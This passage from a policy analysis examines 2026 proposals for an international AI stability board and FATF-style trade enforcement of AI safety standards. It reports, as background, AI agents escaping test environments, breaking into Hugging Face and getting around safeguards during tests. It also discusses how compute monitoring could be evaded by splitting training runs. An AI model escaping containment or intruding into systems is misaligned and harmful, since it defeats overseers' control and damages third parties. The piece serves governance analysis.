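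Carney took these concerns to the G7 summit in Évian, France, where the leaders were to meet the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, calls it only the second G7 summit in 52 years to include a formal session with private companies. The first was in 2011, with internet firms. Carney warned beforehand not to expect the summit to settle the matter.

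### The call for a board

By September the public argument was more about losing control of AI models than about losing access to them. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the FSB's chair had written to the G20 about frontier AI. On 14 September Carney told Bloomberg that governments needed to coordinate. Platt and Dobby (2026), in *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*, quote him saying that a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense". He also expected the board to help the industry create more value.

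Remedies for the two problems can conflict. If more countries had frontier developers, Canada would be safer from another sudden shutdown, but testers would have more companies to examine and a dangerous model could escape from more laboratories. A board could at least collect the facts governments need to weigh the two dangers, such as how quickly hospitals and payment companies could switch to a different model. Carney has not explained how he would balance them.

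Solomon met G20 ministers on 18 September to discuss AI safety and raised the board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he gives the board a more specific job, saying it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. He adds that safe AI would need global regulation "in the sense of model testing and evaluation".

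The Financial Stability Board (FSB) leaves the examination of banks to national supervisors, and an AI stability board could likewise leave the testing of models to national institutes. Before a developer released a model, for example, the British AI Security Institute might test whether it helps with cyberattacks, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute whether it deceives its users, both using methods the board had agreed on. The board would send the results to all its members, and each government would decide whether the model could be sold in its own market. Governments without a law that lets them block a model could only ask the developer to wait.

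Alternatively, the board could test models itself. It would then need computing power, specialists and secure storage for companies' most valuable property, and would look more like the standards body that Hassabis proposed than like the FSB. Solomon's remarks fit either design.

In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, China, Carney described a smaller set of tasks. He said international cooperation should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons on responding to incidents, according to NDTV. He may have meant this as a first step towards the full board, or he may have lowered his aims to what other leaders would accept.

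| Subject | What Carney and Solomon have proposed | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate models before release | Who tests, what counts as a pass, whether a failure stops the release |
| Monitoring | Develop shared methods | What companies and governments must disclose |
| Incidents | Share lessons on how to respond | Whether reporting is compulsory and who sees the reports |
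| Members | No list, though Canada has talked to G7, G20 and Chinese leaders | Which countries join and how they decide |
| Companies | No stated role | Whether they get seats or only a hearing |
| Funding and host | Nothing | Who pays and where the staff work |

Some of this vagueness is normal. G20 leaders announced the FSB in April 2009 and endorsed its first charter five months later. A government that sets voting rules before it has partners may also attract fewer of them. But the FSB replaced the ten-year-old Financial Stability Forum, whose members already worked together. The closest thing to a predecessor for Canada's board is the network of AI safety institutes, which has no ministers and does not include China.

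Canada has also been unclear about whether it wants to lead. When journalists asked Solomon this on 23 September, he pointed to domestic measures, including planned rules for chatbots (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). He did claim a "very leading" role for Canada in research, because the government is investing $150 million in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

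On 3 December Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the need for a board had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to set something up very quickly. He did not directly answer when asked whether the board was confirmed, but said Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News. Days earlier the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export control system. Solomon also announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study cyber defence. That can pay for some research, but it is far too little for an institute to test frontier models regularly for a group of countries.

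### Washington's refusal and the hotline

Canada's board would need the United States more than any other member, because American companies build most frontier models. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. President Trump repeated this to the UN General Assembly on 22 September and promised to oppose any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. At a Security Council discussion of AI the next day, Kratsios said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

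Trump's main reason is that the United States is ahead. After talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that week, he told reporters that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others, The Irish Times reports. This is a serious objection to foreign inspectors, who could learn how a model works and pass it on. It is a weaker objection to a body that shares only test results and warnings. The United States has belonged to the FSB since 2009 without giving up any authority over its banks, and it could join a similar board for AI on the same terms. It would expect to gain less, though, because American officials had seen foreign banks endanger American ones by 2009, but they now see foreign AI developers mostly as competitors.

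Kratsios also argued at the Security Council that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. Canada could accept this and still disagree with his conclusion, since joint testing is one way for governments to understand AI.

Trump and Xi did agree on a hotline for alerting each other's governments to high-risk AI incidents, which does one of a stability board's jobs for two countries. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into power stations in China and Canada, Washington could use the hotline to warn Beijing, while Ottawa would have to rely on its existing contacts. The hotline also shows that Washington will share a warning when it thinks silence is more dangerous. Extending it to other governments would formally be a modest change, but each additional country that learns of an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely.

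Canada is poorly placed to persuade Trump. It pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August, and more than 70% of its exports go there. Trump has also said the growing calls for AI regulation are the product of a conspiracy, which leaves little room to negotiate over details.

### China's preference for the United Nations

China is the only other country with leading frontier developers, and its government says it wants international governance. At the Security Council its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a framework based on consensus in which the UN would have an important role. He also criticised countries that form small, exclusive technology groups and make others choose sides. He was referring to Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supplies of chips and AI less dependent on China.

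Beijing would probably see a stability board that began in the G7 as another group that excludes China. One that began in the G20 would include China from the start, as the Financial Stability Board did. China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, so it has less need for an institution designed by Canada.

The Chinese position has advantages for other countries because the UN includes nearly every government, while most countries in the Global South have no part in the AI initiatives of the G7 and its partners. But any of the 193 member states, including China, can delay a framework that needs their consensus. Chinese officials can therefore support global rules at the UN for years before any rule applies to a Chinese laboratory.

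Carney discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), Canada's summary said the two leaders would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but it named no body or timetable. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) mentions AI only in Carney's remarks, in a list of areas for cooperation that also includes trade and tourism. Xi's list includes the digital economy, and he asked Canada to help uphold the authority of the UN. Neither account refers to a stability board.

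Closer work with China on AI would also be controversial in Canada. The Business Times' *China-Canada relations more stable, Carney says as he meets Xi* (2026) reports that human rights groups and security analysts already object to Carney's policy towards Beijing. Canadian intelligence has found that China interfered in at least two federal elections, though Beijing denies any interest in interfering. A detailed incident report can also help an attacker. If Canada told a board that included China about an unrepaired flaw an AI model had found in its power grid, it would be informing a government it suspects of hostile activity. Such a board could share general lessons and contact details with all members, and pass on technical details only after software companies had fixed the flaw.

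### Finland and Norway, and Britain's G20 plan

Other governments have made plans that compete with Canada's proposed board or could absorb it. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warn that AI systems have recently got around safeguards during tests. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

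Carney signed the appeal, along with the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and other countries. It had 22 signatories at its launch, not including the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). About 400 scientists published their own letter in October.

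The biggest difference from Canada's plan is verification. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. The IAEA sends inspectors, whereas the FSB relies on its members to report honestly. Canada can support both by treating a stability board as a first step that needs no treaty, but the two would compete for staff because few people can test a frontier model.

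The thresholds would also be hard to enforce without inspectors. Suppose states agreed to meet whenever a model could break into a power station's control system without human help. The developer would normally notice this ability first, perhaps months before the model's planned release. If the developer had no duty to report it, the states might hear about it only after an accident. The appeal leaves both the thresholds and a testing regime to later negotiations.

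Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should also consider a UN framework convention on AI, like the one on climate change. A convention would let them agree on broad aims first and binding rules later. The history of the climate convention, which dates from 1992, suggests that agreeing on binding rules can take a very long time.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Burnham is especially worried about AI systems that could improve themselves with little or no human direction. He wants developers to be open about the risks they find, and he wants independent experts to test the most advanced models. He has asked the AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards and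 to offer its expertise to other countries. Carney welcomed the plan and said Canada was ready to work on it with Britain and the rest of the G20.

This is probably the best opening for Canada's board. The G20 created the FSB and includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, and the British institute has more experience testing frontier models than any other public body Canada could work with. But the G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could keep any mention of a board out of the group's statements. Burnham could also get his standards adopted without a new institution, which would leave Canada with a set of tests but nobody to check whether governments used them.

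| Initiative | Forum | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's stability board | Talks with G7 and G20 ministers | Test models, monitor AI, share lessons | Proposal |
| Finnish and Norwegian institution | UN | Set standards, verify compliance, convene states | Appeal, still open for signature at its launch |
| US–China hotline | Two governments | Warn of high-risk incidents | Agreed in September |
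| British agenda | G20 | Agree on rules for safe development | Planned for 2027 |

### Starting without Washington

If the United States will not join, other countries could start without it. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr make the best-developed argument for this in a Project Syndicate essay, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Middle powers are countries with considerable economic weight but less power than the United States or China. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU, and suggest that these countries let companies sell AI in their markets only after pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

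How large would such a group have to be? Suppose its members ask a developer to hold back a new model worldwide for 30 days of testing, and bar the model from their markets for a year if the developer refuses. Let R be the revenue the developer expects from the model in that year, and s the share of it that comes from the group's markets. Waiting costs the developer about (30/365)R, and refusing costs it sR. It does better by waiting if

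s > 30/365 ≈ 8%.

Canada produces only about 2% of world output, so it could not make this demand alone. The countries that LaForge and Orr name produce between a quarter and a third, although their share of spending on AI may be smaller. To get a six-month delay, a group would need to account for about half of the developer's sales, which is more than these countries could offer. These estimates leave out competition. If a rival releases its model first and keeps the customers it wins, the developer loses more than a month's revenue by waiting, so the group has to be larger or make the same demand of the rival.

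The group also has to be willing to carry out its threat, which would hurt its own companies. Dave McKay, the head of Royal Bank of Canada, said in September that countries need the most advanced AI tools to protect themselves against cyberattacks, and that companies were releasing those tools only selectively outside the United States. Carney complained in June that Canada had lost access to a model, so a developer might doubt that the group would now refuse one. The threat is more believable if buyers can use a competitor's model or an older one while they wait, so Carney's policy of diversifying suppliers would strengthen it.

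The middle powers' lack of frontier developers is a deeper weakness. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral, but the leading models come from American and Chinese laboratories. Examiners from middle powers can see an unreleased American model only if the company shows it to them and the US government does not object. The June order covered every foreign national, so it would have shut out Canadian examiners as well as Canadian customers. Pressuring the company would not have helped, because it could not overrule the Commerce Department.

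Market access also gives governments no leverage over models that companies use only internally or that anyone can download. It works best on firms that want many paying customers abroad, which include most leading American developers but not criminals or foreign armies.

Middle powers already have some authority and plans to cooperate. The EU can fine developers and restrict their models under its AI Act, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that Europe will work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. LaForge and Orr also recommend shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents, neither of which would require threatening anyone. American companies might welcome a single test accepted by a dozen countries in place of a separate test for each.

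A board that began with this work could be useful without the United States and would already exist if a later American government wanted to join. The risk is that its members treat it as a substitute for the frontier developers' governments and wait for warnings that never come. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, including red lines that no developer may cross. They hope this will also push the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards. Other proposals address more fully how to use trade to enforce such rules.

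### Who gets a seat, and which harms count

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) who also worked with the G20, thinks governments have invited the wrong people and defined the problem too narrowly. In IPS Journal she criticises the Security Council meeting of 23 September, where AI company heads called for caution while racing to build more powerful models. Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry and government. Apart from the countries' own representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South. Ramos points out that the UN could have invited Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate who chairs its scientific panel with Bengio.

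Canada's board could easily repeat this pattern. If Carney copies the FSB's membership, South Africa will be the only African country in it, and any company seats will go to firms from a few rich countries. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, so some African governments want a say. The plan's supporters can reply that a small group agrees faster and can consult the rest of the world afterwards. The FSB consults its regional groups this way, but those groups have no vote.

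Ramos also complains that the meeting left out harms that people already experience. She lists discrimination by algorithms, job losses, unequal access to computing power, damage to young people's mental health and violence against women online, and argues that such harms can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. A stability board that took on all of these would have a very broad mandate. The Digital Stability Board that Canadian researchers designed in 2021 had the same problem. It covered issues from privacy to elections, and governments disagreed about most of them.

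But some of the harms on her list are systemic in the ordinary sense. Suppose 100 employers each screen job applicants with a different program, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. A rejected candidate can apply elsewhere and will almost certainly get past another program. If all 100 employers use the same model, the same 10% may be rejected everywhere. This is a shared weakness that no single employer can see, like the similar assets that many banks held before 2008. A board could accept part of Ramos's criticism without taking on every problem with AI by asking whether a harm comes from many people depending on the same system.

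Ramos wants an international body and thinks governments can create one quickly. She cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force of 1989. The United States helped to found both. Her article also includes a less encouraging example. In 2021 countries agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but the effort unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States in 2025. The companies with the most to lose from that tax were American, as are most of the developers an AI board would have to supervise.

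Ramos's advice on how to run the body is more useful to Canada than her historical account. She recommends an independent technical staff like the one that assesses each country under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Members approve each assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block its own report, but in the FSB a single member can block a decision. Ramos would also accept different national laws if they achieved comparable results, which would let Canada, Japan and the EU join without first agreeing on a common AI act.

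Her hardest question is who would represent each country. The Basel Committee works because its members do roughly the same job at home and can change the rules for their own banks. Few countries have an AI ministry, and according to Ramos the existing ones cannot investigate companies or punish them. One government might send a digital minister, another a spy agency and a third a trade official. Solomon could speak for Canada, but he would have to ask other ministers and regulators to carry out much of what he agreed to.

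## Enforcing AI standards through trade: the proposals of 2026

Canada's plan, like the FSB, has no way to punish a government that agrees to a standard and then ignores it. Chatham House makes a similar complaint about most of the international institutions that have taken up AI. Two proposals from 2026 would fill the gap by copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets standards against money laundering. Shlomit Wagman (2026) set out hers in May in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Robert Trager (2026), who studies the international governance of AI at Oxford, published his in Foreign Affairs on 3 December. Under both plans, countries that regulate AI badly would lose some of their trade.

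### How the FATF puts pressure on governments

G7 leaders created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in their summit declaration, after the cocaine boom of the 1980s had sent huge sums of criminal money through ordinary banks. The FATF wrote 40 Recommendations on matters such as identifying customers and reporting suspicious payments. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank. Only 40 jurisdictions are full members of the FATF, up from 16 at the start.

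Every few years, officials from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction. They read its laws and interview its regulators and police, but do not inspect individual banks. They grade the laws and their results separately. A country with serious gaps usually gets a year to begin closing them. If it does too little, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan of reforms with its government. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and members must apply extra checks to transactions with them. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the blacklist in 2022.

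The FATF cannot fine anyone, so most of the pressure comes from banks. Suppose a New York bank earns $300,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a bank abroad. Checking those payments costs $50,000, and each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that the bank misses something and has to pay $1.9 billion, roughly what HSBC paid the US authorities in 2012. That risk costs $95,000 a year on average, leaving a profit of $155,000. If the FATF then lists the foreign bank's country, the checks might cost $100,000 and the chance of a fine might rise to 1 in 5,000. The average cost of the risk would rise to $380,000 a year, and the New York bank would lose $180,000 a year on average, so it would probably close the account without being ordered to.

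The FATF can also change its standards quickly. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### What a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold made the best-known estimate of how grey-listing affects capital flows in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Because grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of many country characteristics to control for. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF grey-listed a country, or $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion. Foreign direct investment fell by about 3% of GDP, and so did purchases of shares and bonds.

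This is a very large effect, but its exact size is uncertain. A government that neglects money laundering may also neglect other things investors care about, and no study can control for all of them. Other studies have found smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. They found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on international banking flows.

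Governments do seem to respond to being listed. The political scientist Julia Morse studied the lists of 2010 to 2015 and found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. She attributes much of this to pressure from banks and investors. For an AI board, this response may matter more than how much capital a listed country actually loses, because a government may pass a law to avoid a penalty that would have turned out to be small.

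### Banks that leave and laws that do nothing

When a bank leaves a risky country, its honest customers lose service too. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar (2020), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. Low profits and American sanctions also drove banks away, so FATF standards are only one cause. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of several money transfer companies, including the largest one serving Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad.

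The FATF acknowledged part of this problem in October 2024, when it changed its criteria so that evaluators focus on members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion.

Many countries have also passed the laws without applying them effectively. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. On one of the most important subjects, finding out who really owns a company, 52% had the necessary laws but only 9% were applying them effectively.

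Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the same rule in an experiment. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing the owners, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Tax havens had been under more pressure from the FATF and others, so this may be evidence that pressure works. It also suggests that the countries with the most influence over the standards were not the best at keeping them.

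### Certifying countries: the 2023 paper

Trager had been working on an AI version of this system for three years. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws and regulators met a minimum international standard. Each country's own regulators would deal with the companies. This would protect trade secrets better than international inspection, because no foreign official would need to enter an American laboratory. Two of the co-authors worked for Microsoft.

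Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to that country. Ordinarily each member would be tempted to keep trading and leave enforcement to the others, so Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement a condition of certification.

Suppose ten members agree not to buy from an uncertified country, and one of them breaks the ban because the country's AI services are cheap. That member would lose its own certificate, and the other nine would have to stop trading with it. A member that wanted to trade freely with the uncertified country would first have to persuade the others to drop the rule. This reverses the usual situation, in which governments have to act together to enforce an agreement.

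The paper covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under the direct authority of a state for purposes such as defence and intelligence, where agreement would take longer. A government could exploit this exclusion by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry. Experts, civil society groups and countries with and without frontier developers would have seats on the organisation's board. Poorer countries without inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

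### Trager's board of 2026

Trager returned to the idea after the break-ins of 2026, which he says began when about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environments. He thinks China and the United States will not sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, but that governments could create his board within months. The board would work in five steps.

1. Leaders or ministers found the board by declaration, as the G7 did with the FATF.
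2. The members adopt common standards. These could ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluation of companies. They could also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process.
3. Each member writes the standards into its law, and the board checks whether it has done so. The board certifies countries that meet the standards and publicly names those that do not.
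4. Members refuse to import AI products and services whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries. They also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models.
5. The board follows what companies do through information from computing providers, which rent out servers and chips, and through agreements with the leading developers.

The fourth step relies on only a few countries making the equipment for advanced chips. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print the circuits, while Germany could withhold optical equipment and South Korea memory. Japan and Taiwan could stop supplying materials. Members that comply would be rewarded with access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a summary of the essay by the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

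The main change since 2023 is the role of computing providers. In the earlier paper, tracking important resources was optional, and a registry of specialised chips was something to explore. In the new plan, providers would look for breaches in their own systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. Every member would impose the same duty, so providers would have less reason to fear losing customers to a competitor that checks less closely. A worldwide registry of computing power could follow.

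Governments would make the decisions and companies would only provide information, a smaller role than Bremmer and Suleyman wanted for them.

### Wagman's panels

Wagman worked inside the FATF system for years. She headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, helped coordinate action against the financing of Islamic State, and worked on rules for crypto-assets that more than 120 countries have adopted. She thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world.

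Her system would begin with shared commitments on risks that governments already agree about. Officials would turn these into criteria based on outcomes, since detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Panels of independent experts from the public and private sectors would then judge whether companies and states met the criteria. Those that did would gain trust, market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. She wants the United States and China to reach an understanding first, and a wider group such as the G20 to put pressure on both.

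| | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Wagman, May 2026 | Trager, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to pass | Countries | Countries and companies | Countries |
| What they must show | Laws and regulators that meet a minimum standard | Good outcomes | Safety rules in national law |
| Who judges | A new international organisation | Panels of experts from both sectors | The board, using data from providers and developers |
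| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products and inputs | Loss of market access, with rising costs | Loss of trade in AI products, chips, cloud services and models |
| How it starts | A summit, perhaps with a small group | A US–China understanding and a coalition such as the G20 | A declaration, without the US or China if necessary |

Judging by outcomes works for money laundering, because it happens every day and the police can count cases, seizures and convictions, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe each year is 2% under careless regulation and 0.2% under careful regulation. The chance of avoiding one for five years would then be about 90% in the careless country and 99% in the careful one, so a panel could learn almost nothing about how well a country regulates from five years without a catastrophe. Wagman's panels would need to count smaller failures,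 such as break-ins during tests, and companies would have to report them honestly.

In September, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) called for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between the two countries. Each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other is held back too. Neither plan can provide much of that confidence while it relies on what governments and companies choose to report.

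The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, would go further than Wagman and give companies votes. It too wants reviews of national regulators, modelled on the FSB and the FATF, with market consequences for those that fall short. States would together have twice as many votes as the other members, divided according to how many leading AI companies each state hosts, with at least one vote each. If there were five member states and six companies with one vote each, four American and two Chinese, the states would have 12 votes. The three states without such companies would get one each, and the other nine would be split six to three between the United States and China. The American government and American companies would then have ten of the 18 votes. Voting together, they could block any criticism of American regulation, unless the rules stopped a country under review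 from voting.

### A country without incident reporting

Suppose a small, wealthy country has data centres with 100,000 advanced chips. Foreign developers rent them at $2 per chip per hour, which brings in about $1.75 billion a year. The country's laws cover theft and data protection but don't require anyone to report AI incidents. During a test there, a foreign developer's model gets into the computers of a water company in a neighbouring state. The data centre's owner notices strange traffic and tells the developer, who ends the test, but neither of them tells a government.

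If Trager's board followed the FATF's timetable, the case might go like this.

**Evaluation.** The evaluators look for a law that requires incident reporting and find none. They do not need to know about the water company to do this. The board tells the government that the law is missing and gives it a year to pass one.

The year passes without a law, perhaps because data centre operators have warned that customers would leave. The board then puts the country on a public grey list. Nobody has to stop trading with it yet, but developers that rent data centres there now have to consider whether members might soon refuse their products. Some move their next training runs elsewhere, and banks charge higher interest on loans for new buildings.

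**Refusal.** A year later the board withdraws the country's certificate, and members stop sending it chips. The chips already there keep working. If the owners normally replace a fifth of them each year, buying 20,000 at $30,000 each, they can no longer do so, and after two years they have 60,000 working chips. At the same rent, their income falls to about $1.05 billion.

A reporting office with a few dozen staff would cost a tiny fraction of the lost $700 million, so the government has good reason to give in long before losing that much. The import ban probably worries the government more than the chip ban, since developers can leave within months while chips take years to wear out. But the import ban is also harder to apply, because customs officers cannot tell from a model where a company trained it. Members would have to rely on the developers' records or on data from the computing providers.

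The threat also depends on suppliers continuing to refuse to sell. The United States tried something similar in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which limited chip exports to most countries. A company such as G42, in the United Arab Emirates, could get more chips by making verifiable security commitments and promising not to use the chips to violate human rights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But in May, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that the new administration wanted a simpler system, and the government dropped the rule days before it was due to take effect. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that the Emirates, India and Singapore had been annoyed at being put in the rule's second tier.

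In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds (Babic and Wong 2026). A supplier country that is willing to sell exceptions to its export controls may do the same with the board's list. A 25% fee on the 20,000 chips in this example would be worth $150 million a year.

A board with many members would at least make the rules less dependent on one president. Unlike under the American rule, the small country would also have had a say in the standard, or could get one by joining.

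### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally have to treat one another's goods alike, so banning imports because of the exporting country's laws could break the rules. In a close precedent, the United States refused shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied this ban, partly because the United States expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States then began to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version.

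An AI board would have a reasonable defence in a WTO dispute if it recognised different laws with comparable results, but a weaker one if it demanded copies of an American or European law. Governments could also appeal to the WTO's national security exception. The practical risk is probably retaliation rather than a binding ruling, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

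Governments could also write the standards into ordinary trade agreements. Tech Policy Press argues that these may become the main way countries shape AI rules, and names the 2019 agreement between China and Mauritius as one of the earliest to mention AI. Two countries can agree faster than forty, but a developer could still find a third country with no such agreement.

### Can the members list Washington or Beijing?

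The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Trager wants both to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, with no exemption from the rules, according to Actualno. The seats are meant to attract them, but if listing needs consensus, either country can block its own listing. The OECD's "consensus minus one" rule, which Gabriela Ramos recommends, would remove that veto, though each country's allies could still object on its behalf.

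The FATF's history is discouraging here. It has grey-listed members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But it did not list the United States after its evaluators gave the country's rules for identifying who owns companies the lowest possible mark in 2016. Congress later passed a law that raised the mark, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that law.

Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did, because membership would make it easier to sell their technology abroad. He also sees signs that both governments are more worried about AI than before. Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control, and in November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint safeguards. If the United States and China stayed out, the board could still reduce the danger from other countries, and American and Chinese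 companies would have to follow its rules or lose customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

The argument about customers is fairly strong. A developer may accept a month of testing to keep even a tenth of its sales. The argument about supplies is much weaker. To pressure the United States, Taiwan would have to stop sending chips to the country it relies on for weapons, and the Netherlands would have to stop sending machines that contain American parts. Trump could respond with tariffs or his own export controls. Few governments would risk that over a missing law on incident reports.

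The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* similarly concludes that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development, but can bring governments together and draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. There is support for this limited role. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call for an international AI institution by late October, according to PYMNTS.

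### Are paper laws enough?

Trager answers that the board could easily verify whether a country has adopted the standards, because laws are public. For example, it could check without visiting California whether the US government requires companies to report AI incidents. This is true, but the FATF's figures on company ownership show that many countries pass laws they do not apply. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) makes the same point about money laundering rules in general, and warns that criminals could train AI on different countries' laws to find the weakest.

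The small country in the example could pass a reporting law in the eleventh month, appoint two officials, never ask a question and still keep its certificate. The AI board could assess results as well as laws, as the FATF does, without inspecting any company. Evaluators could take incidents that became public elsewhere, check whether the country's regulator already knew about them, and ask how many reports it had received. A country with 100,000 chips would be expected to explain why it had received no reports in three years.

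Even a diligent regulator depends on companies knowing what has happened. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. A reporting law would have made Anthropic report them earlier only if the law had also required such searches.

### What computing providers can see

A bank knows the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. A computing provider knows who rented the chips, how many, for how long and how much data went in and out, but it often cannot see what the customer is computing, and many customers would leave if it could.

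This is enough to notice a large training run. Suppose the board wants to know about every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer with 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18 a second and reaches the threshold in

10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Any provider would notice 10,000 chips running together for a month. If the developer instead used 2,000 chips at each of five providers, each would see only 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Splitting a run this way is slow and awkward, but to catch it someone would have to add up the providers' reports, which Trager's registry could make possible.

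Other dangers would leave no such trace. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills, and their activity might have looked normal to a provider. A criminal who uses a stolen or open-source model may need only a few chips.

Some of the biggest developers supply their own computing power. Google trains its models on chips it designs, in data centres it owns, so a rule that providers must report on their customers would have Google reporting on itself. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to others, but Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be a poor judge of the developer it has invested in.

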